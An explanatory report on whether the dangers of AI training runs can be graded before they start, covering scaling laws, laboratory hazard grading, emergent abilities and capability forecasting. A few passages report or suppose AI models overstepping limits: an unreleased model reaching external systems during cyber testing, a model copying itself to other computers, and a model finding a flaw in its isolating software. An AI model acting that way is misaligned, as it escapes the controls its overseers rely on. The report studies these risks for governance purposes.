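# Can the hazards of an AI training run be graded before it starts?

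## What it means to grade a training run before it starts

A hazard grade is a level of danger that an organisation assigns to a piece of work before the work begins. The grade determines which precautions apply and who has to approve the work. Laboratories that handle toxic gases, pathogens or radioactive material use such grades, and some AI developers and legislators want something similar for the large training runs that produce systems such as GPT and Claude. Grading a training run is difficult because nobody programs the abilities of these systems one by one, and some abilities have surprised the people who trained them. People disagree about whether such surprises make advance grading unworkable.

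### What happens in a training run

A training run is one continuous effort to train a model, from the first stage, called pretraining, through the later stages, called post-training.

The model is a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The developer gathers an enormous quantity of text and code and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about chemistry at any step, which is why CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes what a new model can do as "discovered, not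 designed".

Post-training turns a pretrained model, which continues text, into one that follows instructions and completes tasks. Much of this work is reinforcement learning (RL): the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, an automatic check scores the result, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model often has tools that let it run code, open files and sometimes reach a network, so it already acts on computers during RL, whereas in pretraining it only predicts text.

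Throughout the run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. These protect against hardware failure and give testers something to examine before training ends.

### Loss and the basic scaling law

During pretraining, developers watch the loss more than any other number. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens in a sample of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the three values (with natural logarithms) are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.46. Lower is better, and a model that gave every right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

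Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more computation, or compute, which they count in arithmetic operations. The basic scaling law is

L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

where C is the training compute and L(C) the loss that a run of that size reaches. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. The factor a sets how much avoidable loss remains at one unit of compute, and the exponent b sets how fast that remainder shrinks.

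A realistic b for language models can be calculated from two other exponents, assuming that one part of the avoidable loss falls as the model gets more parameters, with exponent α, and another falls as it sees more data, with exponent β. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) sets out. When compute is split optimally between the two, both parts of the loss shrink at the same rate, so b equals αβ/(α+β). *Predict before you train* (2026), which applies the method to particle physics, quotes α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 from the language-model study behind DeepMind's model Chinchilla, which gives a b of about 0.15.

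In this example, the unit of compute is one small run, and E = 1.7 and a = 1 are round numbers chosen for illustration. The last column converts the loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would be equally hard to guess among.

| Compute | Avoidable loss | Total loss | As hard as guessing among |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 | 15 tokens |
| 10 | 0.71 | 2.41 | 11 tokens |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 9 tokens |
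| 1,000 | 0.35 | 2.05 | 8 tokens |

Halving the avoidable loss takes a hundredfold increase in compute. The gains are small but regular, so a developer who has paid for the runs in the first three rows can estimate the result of the fourth before paying for it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence to the fact that the pattern holds over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers use cheap models to predict the performance of expensive ones.

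The law still has to be fitted with care. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted results from Pythia, a family of openly available models, as a function of model size. The exponent changed by nearly a factor of two depending on whether the fit included the constant E. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that slopes can differ between experimental regimes, and treats the law as a local empirical model that may not carry over to every setting. The law also covers only pretraining, because RL optimises task scores, which next-token loss does not measure.

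Raw compute is also a flawed measure because training methods improve. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute because its developers trained a smaller model on four times as much data. To compare runs that use different methods, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. If a new method achieves with one unit of compute what the old method needed three units to achieve, the new run's compute is multiplied by three. The multiplier depends on which ability researchers measure. A change in data that triples effective compute for writing code may do much less for chemistry.

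### How laboratories grade hazards

The American Chemical Society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015) distinguishes hazard from risk. A hazard is a potential for harm inherent in a substance or activity, while risk also includes how likely and how severe the harm is. For example, benzene is a hazard because it can cause cancer, and handling it in a fume hood lowers the risk without changing the hazard.

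The work planning rules of Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California, show how a grade works in practice. The person in charge of an activity first describes its materials, processes and equipment. They then pick its hazards from a catalogue in which the laboratory's safety division has already given each hazard a level from 1 to 3. The highest level among the chosen hazards becomes the level of the whole activity and determines which approvals it needs.

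| Level | Examples | Who must approve | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common chemicals in a fume hood, stepladders | Activity lead and project lead | Every three years |
| 2 | Common corrosives, forklifts | The same, plus the division's safety coordinator where the division wants it | Every two years |
| 3 | Toxic gas, live electrical exposure | The same, plus safety coordinator and division director, after safety specialists concur | Every year |

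The catalogue also supplies the controls. Some are required, and the activity lead can switch others off. If the work, the hazards or the controls change significantly, the activity goes back for review.

This involves little forecasting. Toxic gas is level 3 whatever the experiment shows. The grade depends on what goes into the work, which the laboratory knows, and on other people's experience with that input, which the catalogue already records. A developer planning a training run also knows some inputs: the compute, the data, the methods and the tools the model will have. Some laws set thresholds in compute because developers know it in advance. But developers have no agreed catalogue that connects these inputs to dangers.

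### Why exploratory work strains the method

The hazards of research are hard to grade in advance because the purpose of an experiment is to find out what happens. A sample analysis sheet that Virginia Tech reprints from the chemists' guide lists reviewing "all possible reactions and outcomes" as the remedy for an unintended reaction. St. Olaf College tells its laboratory users not to begin a procedure until they can answer every "what if" question about it. Taken literally, such rules would stop much research, since someone who could list every outcome would have little reason to run the experiment.

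After an explosion injured a graduate student at Texas Tech University in 2010, the US Chemical Safety Board found that the available standards suited industrial plants and did not transfer to academic laboratories. The chemists' guide was written in response to that finding. It includes its own four-level grading scale but acknowledges that the scale has limits for complex, high-hazard or first-time tasks. For those, it suggests adding a structured round of "what if" questions.

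Laboratories also have ways of working when hazards are unknown. St. Olaf assumes that a substance of unknown toxicity is hazardous. The American Chemical Society advises groups that are new to hazard analysis to proceed carefully on a small scale, perhaps with extra protection. Berkeley Lab's rules list "unpredictable" work among the kinds that managers must review and authorise.

The developer of a general-purpose model could describe its training in complete detail and still say almost nothing about how the model will be used, a difficulty that chemists seldom face. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that risk management standards start with a system's purpose, boundaries and users. Most of the AI standards were written when systems had narrow jobs, whereas a general-purpose model can do many things.

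A model can do harm before release, so waiting until it exists to grade it may be too late. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) asks for risk assessment before development as well, because somebody may steal or leak a dangerous model that its developer never meant to publish. Controls against theft have to be in place during training. Some company rules come close to grading only finished models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies its risk process to models that the company has deployed externally, and in some cases internally.

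### Hold points and re-planning

When a plan cannot cover everything, the people doing the work need a way to stop and revise it.

A hold point is a stage, fixed in advance, at which work stops until stated conditions are met. Planners of hazardous nuclear work write hold points into the instructions for a job, along with the order of tasks. A hypothetical training run might stop after a tenth of the planned compute so that testers can measure the checkpoint's hacking skill. It would continue only if the score was below a set figure or stronger security was already working. Saving a checkpoint counts as a hold point only if the run stops while testers examine the saved copy.

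Re-planning means revising the hazard analysis and the controls partway through the work in response to new information. It can happen at a hold point or at any other time. Under the chemists' guide, an investigator who meets unexpected conditions should pause and check whether the analysis still fits. The guide's list of changes that should prompt this check includes scaling up and creating materials with unknown hazards, and a frontier training run resembles both.

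AI developers have adopted parts of this approach. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically call for tests during training and before and after deployment. The UK government document suggests testing at checkpoints chosen in advance, partly to catch errors in the predictions developers made before the run, and says the results could inform a decision to pause.

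### Four things a grade might have to forecast

People who argue about whether a training run is predictable often have different predictions in mind. A grade might have to rest on predictions of the model's general level of capability, its specific dangerous capabilities, its propensities, or its conduct during training.

The general level of capability is how good the model will be overall, as measured by its loss or its average score across many tests. Scaling laws apply most directly to this.

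Dangerous capabilities include finding and exploiting software flaws, manipulating people, and helping someone make a biological weapon. An average can change smoothly even when its components do not. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds this pattern in the loss, where the shape of the overall curve depends mainly on how many tokens the model learns at each stage, and hardly on the path of any single token. A forecast of the average is therefore not automatically enough to predict when a model will gain a particular skill. Whether developers can derive such predictions from it is one of the main points of contention.

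Propensities are how a model tends to use the capabilities it has. One model may be able to break into a server but reliably refuse, while a less capable model may try without being asked. The UK document separates dangerous capabilities from what it calls controllability, meaning a tendency to apply capabilities in ways that neither users nor developers want. The two overlap, since the document's example of a controllability problem is a model copying itself to other computers, which is at least as much a capability as a tendency. The distinction still matters for grading because post-training can change a model's propensities without adding much to its capabilities.

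Conduct during training, meaning what a model does before anyone has declared it finished, became a practical concern in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing, and that it also paused its largest planned RL run. The incident happened during a test, not a training task, but RL puts a model in a similar position, with tools and a goal. A grade that covers conduct during training has to be right from the first day of RL, because a test of the finished model would come too late.

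### What "defeated" could mean

The claim that unpredictable capabilities defeat advance grading can mean three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

One view is that a training run can't be graded before it starts, because nothing known by then gives any reason to place it at one level instead of another. Anyone who holds this view has to address the laboratory habit of treating the unknown as hazardous, which assigns a grade based on ignorance alone. They might answer that such a grade is arbitrary, or that a run with no known upper limit on its danger has no place on the scale.

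A weaker claim is that the grade is too coarse to guide controls. If every large run is graded "high", the grade may be correct and still leave the developer unsure whether to focus on guarding the model against theft, cutting it off from the internet or screening its knowledge of biology, all of which cost different amounts.

A grade may also be specific enough to act on but wrong too often. Grading a dangerous run too low leaves it without the controls it needs, while grading a run too high wastes money and time. A laboratory might tolerate under-grading one activity in twenty if the worst outcome is a cut hand, but none if it is a release of toxic gas. The tolerable rate also depends on whether a hold point would catch the mistake before it did harm.

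Evidence that settles one of these claims may not bear on the others. A single capability that nobody foresaw shows that one forecast failed, but it doesn't show that grading is impossible or how often forecasts fail. A single accurate forecast is equally weak evidence that grading is possible. The answer may also differ among the four things to forecast. For example, a developer could predict a model's general level to within a few per cent and have no idea what the model will try during RL.

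## The case that unpredictable capabilities defeat advance grading

The case against advance grading rests on capabilities that surprised the people who trained the models. Researchers call these capabilities emergent, and the argument built on them runs as follows:

1. The controls on a training run have to match the dangers that the model will have.
2. Some dangerous capabilities appear in large models even though tests on smaller models showed no usable sign of them.
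3. No known method tells a developer which of these capabilities a planned run will produce, or how much training they will take to appear.
4. A grade that the developer fixes before the run is therefore a guess.

The original evidence comes from three 2022 papers. The models they cover are small by current standards, but policy writers still rely on the pattern they describe.

### Jumps between smaller and larger models

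Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In practice, they looked for test scores that stay at the level of random guessing over a wide range of training compute and then rise well above it. They took most of their results from work that other researchers had already published. In many of the tests, the model received a few solved examples in the prompt and had to solve a new one without further training.

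| Task | Compute at which scores left chance (operations) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10²² | OpenAI's GPT-3, 13 billion parameters |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Google's PaLM, 540 billion parameters |

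The first and last thresholds are about a hundredfold apart, so a developer who knew when arithmetic appeared would still not have known when to expect success on the word test.

Word in Context is also the best example of experts misjudging a model's prospects. The largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing on it. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or next-token training was the cause, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later achieved a significant jump on the test without changing GPT-3's basic design, by scaling PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters with about ten times the compute.

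Some techniques also start to work only at a certain size. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Extra training on written instructions worsened the performance of models trained with 7 × 10²¹ operations or fewer and improved it at 10²³. A developer who tried it on a small model would have concluded that it did harm. But other researchers soon got similar gains from smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues warn that an ability's threshold is not fixed and that better data, for instance, can lower it. A compute threshold from one family of models is therefore an unreliable guide to the next.

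*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares sudden jumps in capability with the smooth fall in loss that scaling laws describe. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. On the MMLU questions, where guessing gives 25%, Gopher models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. A Google model that writes programs went from 6% to 13% correct when its size doubled, after hardly improving over the previous hundredfold increase.

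Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and a single skill to the daily weather, which varies much more. The comparison doesn't explain why a skill improves suddenly, and they write that the reason is unclear.

One possible reason is depth, the number of layers through which a model processes text. Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem with many successive steps may need at least as many layers as steps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers, which rises with the task's difficulty. This barrier exists however the tester scores the answers. Developers could anticipate it, because they choose the number of layers before training, but nobody has worked out such a minimum for hacking or weapons design.

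### A jump within a single run

Capabilities can also form abruptly while one model is training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied in-context learning, a model's ability to predict a text better as it reads more of it. They analysed 34 transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, during training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th.

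In models with more than one layer, the difference stayed below 0.15 for about the first 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the additional context reduces the number of equally likely next tokens by about a third. In the large models, the whole change happened within the first 1 or 2% of training.

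Olsson and colleagues traced the change to a mechanism that they call an induction head. Transformers contain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens into the prediction of the next one. An induction head works with a partner in an earlier layer:

- The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token that came before it.
- The induction head uses these records to find the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared.
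- It then raises the probability that the same token will follow again.

On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models were better after the change at completing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They were worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

The evidence for this mechanism is strongest in small models. One-layer models, which have no earlier layer to supply the record, never developed much in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that a single layer could combine information from neighbouring tokens, one-layer models developed in-context learning and deeper models developed it sooner. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and in some cases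 it comes from just 15 points in training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later reproduced the sudden change in small transformers, where accuracy on a simple task reached 99.99% as the heads formed.

In-context learning matters for safety because it lets users give a model new tasks without retraining it. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, cited the result when it praised OpenAI for planning safety tests at every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic planned them at every fourfold increase. SaferAI wrote that in-context learning emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. Olsson and colleagues report a narrower window, from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is only a doubling of compute for a model of fixed size.

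But the window fell in about the same place in models of very different sizes. Anyone who had seen the change in a small model could have predicted roughly when it would happen in a large one. So a capability can appear suddenly and still be predictable, and only unpredictability is a problem for a grade assigned in advance.

### The argument in policy

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues use these findings to argue that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. They call this the "unexpected capabilities problem". Besides sudden jumps, they argue, it arises because a general-purpose model could be good at so many tasks that testing them all is nearly impossible, and because people keep improving models after release by connecting them to tools, training them on new data or finding better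 prompts. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) lists the same problem among the governance challenges for AI companies.

Anderljung and colleagues write that no rigorous method can reliably determine whether a planned model will have broad and sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They still recommend acting before the model is finished. They advise regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to need regulation. One option is to regulate every general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ operations. They also want developers to run small-scale experiments before training and use the results to predict capabilities, delay the run or schedule more frequent tests. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 94% agreed that leading developers should assess risks before training.

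The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which covers evidence published before December 2025, concludes that researchers still cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will appear, even where overall performance improves steadily. It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable jumps in capability are and do not yet know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces emergence in the terms that Wei and colleagues used, and describes its suddenness as contested.

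Capabilities can also improve unexpectedly after training. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models that became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. The improvement came from a new way of using the models, so a developer could have predicted the effect of training perfectly and still have missed it.

### Capabilities that nobody has thought to measure

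The argument is strongest for capabilities that nobody has tested for. To extrapolate a capability, a developer needs test scores from a series of smaller models, and somebody has to think of the capability before writing the test. Better curve-fitting can't help without those scores. CSET makes this point about prediction in general, and Ganguli and colleagues treat unmeasured tasks as part of their thesis.

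Researchers had rarely studied large language models as recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. When Ganguli and colleagues did, they were surprised to find that the models became better simple recommenders as they grew, with very little relevant training data. The ability had been improving with size before anyone measured it. In another case, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

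Even a widely recognized danger may have no convenient measure. CSET describes an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on whether a language model helps people plan biological attacks. The experiment compared groups with and without a model, and devising and scoring the plans took hundreds of hours. It took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and carry out such trials. Forecasting the result for a future model would need a measure that takes less work and improves steadily with scale, and CSET doubts that developing one would be straightforward.

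Unmeasured capabilities are also a problem for tests of a checkpoint or a finished model, however, because the tester still has to think of what to test. A finished model does have the advantage that many people can explore it without a plan. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that a developer must release a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability this way does so only after many people already have access to it.

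A grade may also not need a complete list of capabilities. The level of a laboratory activity depends on broad kinds of harm, such as poisoning or electrocution, not on every reaction that might occur. A developer could similarly grade a run by the worst harms the model might help cause. These are far fewer than the tasks it might perform, though someone still has to judge whether the planned model could plausibly contribute to them.

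### How well the premises hold up

The 2022 papers show that models gained capabilities nobody had foreseen, but they don't show that predicting them was impossible. Wei and colleagues collected their examples after the models existed. Apart from the misjudgement over Word in Context, they describe no failed attempt to forecast a particular ability.

On six of the tasks, Wei and colleagues also measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answers. This probability rose even among small models whose scores were still close to chance, but Wei and colleagues could not use this early sign to predict when the scores would rise. Critics go further and attribute many of the jumps to the choice of metric, though CSET points out that these critics devised their finer metrics only after the jumps had been found. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability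 should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows steady growth. For grading, that question matters less than whether a developer could have chosen the finer metric before the run.

Some jumps may look sharper than they were because the models compared are far apart in size. GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on addition spans a thirteenfold increase in size, and the two Gopher figures come from models more than fortyfold apart. A skill could grow steadily across such a gap and still look like a jump on the chart. Each point is also a single model, so chance differences between training runs may add to the effect.

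The examples are also little help in estimating how often a grade would be wrong. Wei and colleagues were looking for tasks with jumps, and four of their main examples come from a collection of more than 200 benchmarks. Their list shows that jumps occur but not how common they are. The abilities were not dangerous either. Ganguli and colleagues call their own examples "relatively anodyne" and infer that harmful abilities may emerge in the same way. That inference is reasonable, but supporting it requires evidence from dangerous capabilities, which these papers do not have.

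The claim that no method can predict capabilities describes what was known at a particular time. CSET describes forecasting competitions in which researchers in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests in 2022. Their 2022 forecasts for the following year were much more accurate. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a bad forecast one year need not be followed by another the next.

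The argument's weakest premise is that controls have to match the particular dangers a model will have. This is true of some controls, such as filtering the training data, since a developer can't decide which biology texts to remove without some idea of what the model might learn from them. But protection against theft, limits on which employees can use the model, and isolation from outside networks during RL work whatever the model turns out to be able to do. A developer can therefore give a run a high grade as a precaution without knowing which danger to expect, much as a chemist treats a substance of unknown toxicity as hazardous.

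Someone who thinks that unpredictability defeats grading has two replies. The first is that giving every large run a high grade is too coarse to guide controls, though this is a weaker claim than that grading is impossible. The second, more serious reply is that even the strictest controls protect only against what their designers had in mind, and an unforeseen capability might be the ability to get around them. If a model found an unknown flaw in the software isolating it, even a high grade would be inadequate. The 2022 papers can't show how likely this is, because adding numbers and answering exam questions pose no threat to the controls.

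## The case that capabilities grow smoothly enough to forecast

The jumps in the 2022 papers are jumps in test scores, which depend on how the test is marked as well as on the model. If a model gets steadily better at each step of a long calculation, but the test gives credit only when the whole answer is right, its score will stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly. People who think capabilities are predictable therefore argue that a developer should forecast the steady improvement and work out the score from it.

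### How a smooth gain turns into a jump

Suppose a task has k steps, the model gets each step right with probability s, and a mistake at one step doesn't make mistakes at other steps more likely. The chance p of getting the whole task right is

p = s^k

With 20 steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
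| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

From the first row to the last, reliability on a single step rises by less than a quarter, while success on the whole task rises about seventyfold.

Taking logarithms of the formula gives −log p = k × (−log s). If each step is one token, −log s is the loss on that token, which ties the task score to the quantity that scaling laws describe. If the loss per step halves, the new success rate is the square root of the old one. A success rate of 1% would rise to 10% after one halving and about 32% after two.

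Small tests also hide early gains in capability. A model with a 1% success rate will more often than not solve none of 50 test problems, and so score the same as a model with no ability.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo propose this explanation for many of the reported jumps. They acknowledge that errors in real text are not independent, but argue that the formula still produces curves of the right shape.

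In their most direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When they marked the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them, the scores improved smoothly. With a larger set of test problems, even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance. Success also fell with the length of the answer, roughly as s^k predicts.

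Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, the benchmark collection from which Wei and colleagues took several of their examples. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only when the model ranks the right option first. This is weaker evidence than it seems if most of the tasks use those two metrics anyway. But when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models on the multiple-choice tasks, using a metric that gives partial credit for the probability on the right option, the jumps disappeared.

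"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also created sudden jumps in measured ability on purpose in small image models, where nobody had reported any. One network got steadily better at reconstructing pictures, but its score jumped when the metric counted only reconstructions with an error below a cutoff. This shows that a metric can produce a jump, though not that metrics produced all the jumps in language models.

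Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggested in its account of the work that people could perhaps stop worrying about emergence. The paper is more cautious and says that language models may still have emergent abilities, some of which may appear abruptly because the underlying scaling law changes slope. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

Schaeffer and colleagues also studied only finished models, whereas a developer grading a run has to extend the curve to a model that does not exist yet.

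### Forecasting GPT-4's programming score

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss by fitting the basic scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The researchers made the prediction shortly after the run started, without looking at partial results, and it was highly accurate.

They also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Instead of extrapolating the share of problems solved, they estimated how often each model solved each problem, took the logarithm of that pass rate, and averaged the logarithms over a group of problems. The average approximately followed

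−(average of log pass rate) = a · C^(−m)

where C is the training compute and a and m are positive constants. This is the same transformation that turns the steep curve of s^k into a multiple of the loss.

The researchers recorded their predictions before training finished, using only information available before it began. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, which the report plots, and almost as good for the other groups. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

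The report also acknowledges that performance on an individual problem may occasionally get worse as models grow. The law describes the average over a group of problems, and very different pass rates can produce the same average. Two problems with pass rates of 50% and 2%, for example, have the same average logarithm as two problems at 10% each. If one of the problems represented a particular kind of attack, the developer could not tell from the forecast whether the model could carry it out half the time or almost never.

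The exclusion of the hardest problems matters even more. Every model in the fit must solve every problem at least once, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and very low rates are hard to measure. The method therefore can't extrapolate a capability that small models never show, however many attempts they get. Many of the dangers that a grade is supposed to anticipate may come from such capabilities.

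Trends can also reverse. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse the larger they were, but GPT-4 did well. A developer who extended the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do badly.

### The two-step method

Meta used a more general method for Llama 3, its 2024 family of openly available models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two steps:

1. From compute to loss. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations. It measured their loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions and fitted a line relating that loss to compute.
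2. From loss to score. Meta then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the loss on the correct answers to the share of questions the models got right. Such a curve is nearly flat for weak models, steep in the middle and nearly flat again close to a perfect score.

Meta made its forecast by putting the planned compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations into the first relation and the resulting loss into the second. The planned run used almost 4,000 times as much compute as the largest small run. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, the method only slightly underestimated the final score.

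To fit the second step, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which was trained with about a fiftieth of Llama 3's compute. The small models alone might have shown only the lower part of the S-curve. A developer with a previous generation of models can use them in the same way, but only for skills those models already had.

ARC Challenge was also an easy benchmark to forecast. The finished 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 83.4% on it and the largest version scored 96.9%, so the forecast could not easily have been far too low. The paper does not show the result for any other benchmark.

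The second step is especially difficult for multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem to the probability that models give to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30. If each of three wrong options gets 0.10, the model answers correctly. If one wrong option gets 0.35 instead, the model answers incorrectly, although its loss on the right option is the same. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) is one later study of the link between compute and task scores.

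Both forecasts were made when pretraining produced most of a model's ability. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after RL, so a forecast of pretraining covered most of the model's ability on those exams. Since 2024, developers have used much more RL to build reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. A law fitted to pretraining runs does not include the gains from this RL.

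### Trends across model generations

The case for forecasting now relies more on trends across successive models, regardless of the mix of methods used to build them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, depending on the data release.

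Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how such an index can work, using a similar one for mathematics. A statistical model gives each AI model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a steepness a. The chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is a standard S-shaped function. An AI model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance. With a steepness of 1, the chance is 12% if the ability is two units lower and 88% if it is two units higher. A forecast of general ability can therefore be converted into a forecast for a particular question, provided someone has already estimated that question's difficulty.

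The ECI trend has held up well recently. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the best model of September 2026 should have scored about 166, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. This was not a true forecast, since Epoch estimated the slope partly from later models, but the slope barely changed in the following months.

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. This measure is easier to relate to danger than an exam score, because a break-in that takes an expert a week is usually more serious than one that takes ten minutes. The UK AI Security Institute also tracks a trend for hacking tasks.

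The time-horizon measure has started to reach its limits. In 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers values above that unreliable with its present tasks. Its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust either.

Trends of this kind are also less specific than scaling laws, because they relate capability to the date rather than to what the developer puts into a run. A developer planning a run ten times larger than usual would get the same forecast as a competitor planning an ordinary one for the same month. The trend gives an expected capability level for the next leading model, and the developer has to use judgement to adjust that level for the planned run.

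### When the slope changes

A trend is useful for forecasting only while its slope stays the same, and the slopes have changed. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are about four months.

How much this matters depends on how far ahead the developer has to look:

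| Time ahead | Growth if the horizon doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times | 5.9 |

A modest safety margin could cover the forecast error for a developer who grades a run a few months before its end, but not for a legislator who writes a threshold to last two years.

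Epoch AI tried to find out when the slopes changed and why. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results on four measures of progress, then tested how well each curve predicted later models' results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, fitted these three best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep.

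A forecaster could not have predicted the new trend from the earlier one alone, because the change came from a new way of training, which extrapolation does not account for. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that recent RL may have concentrated on other kinds of work, though it had little earlier data on the machine-learning tasks. It also warns that the speed-up may be smaller where a program cannot easily check the answers. A forecast of programming ability may therefore be a poor guide to ability in biology.

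In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided new evidence of a change in slope. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and had access to data on unreleased models.

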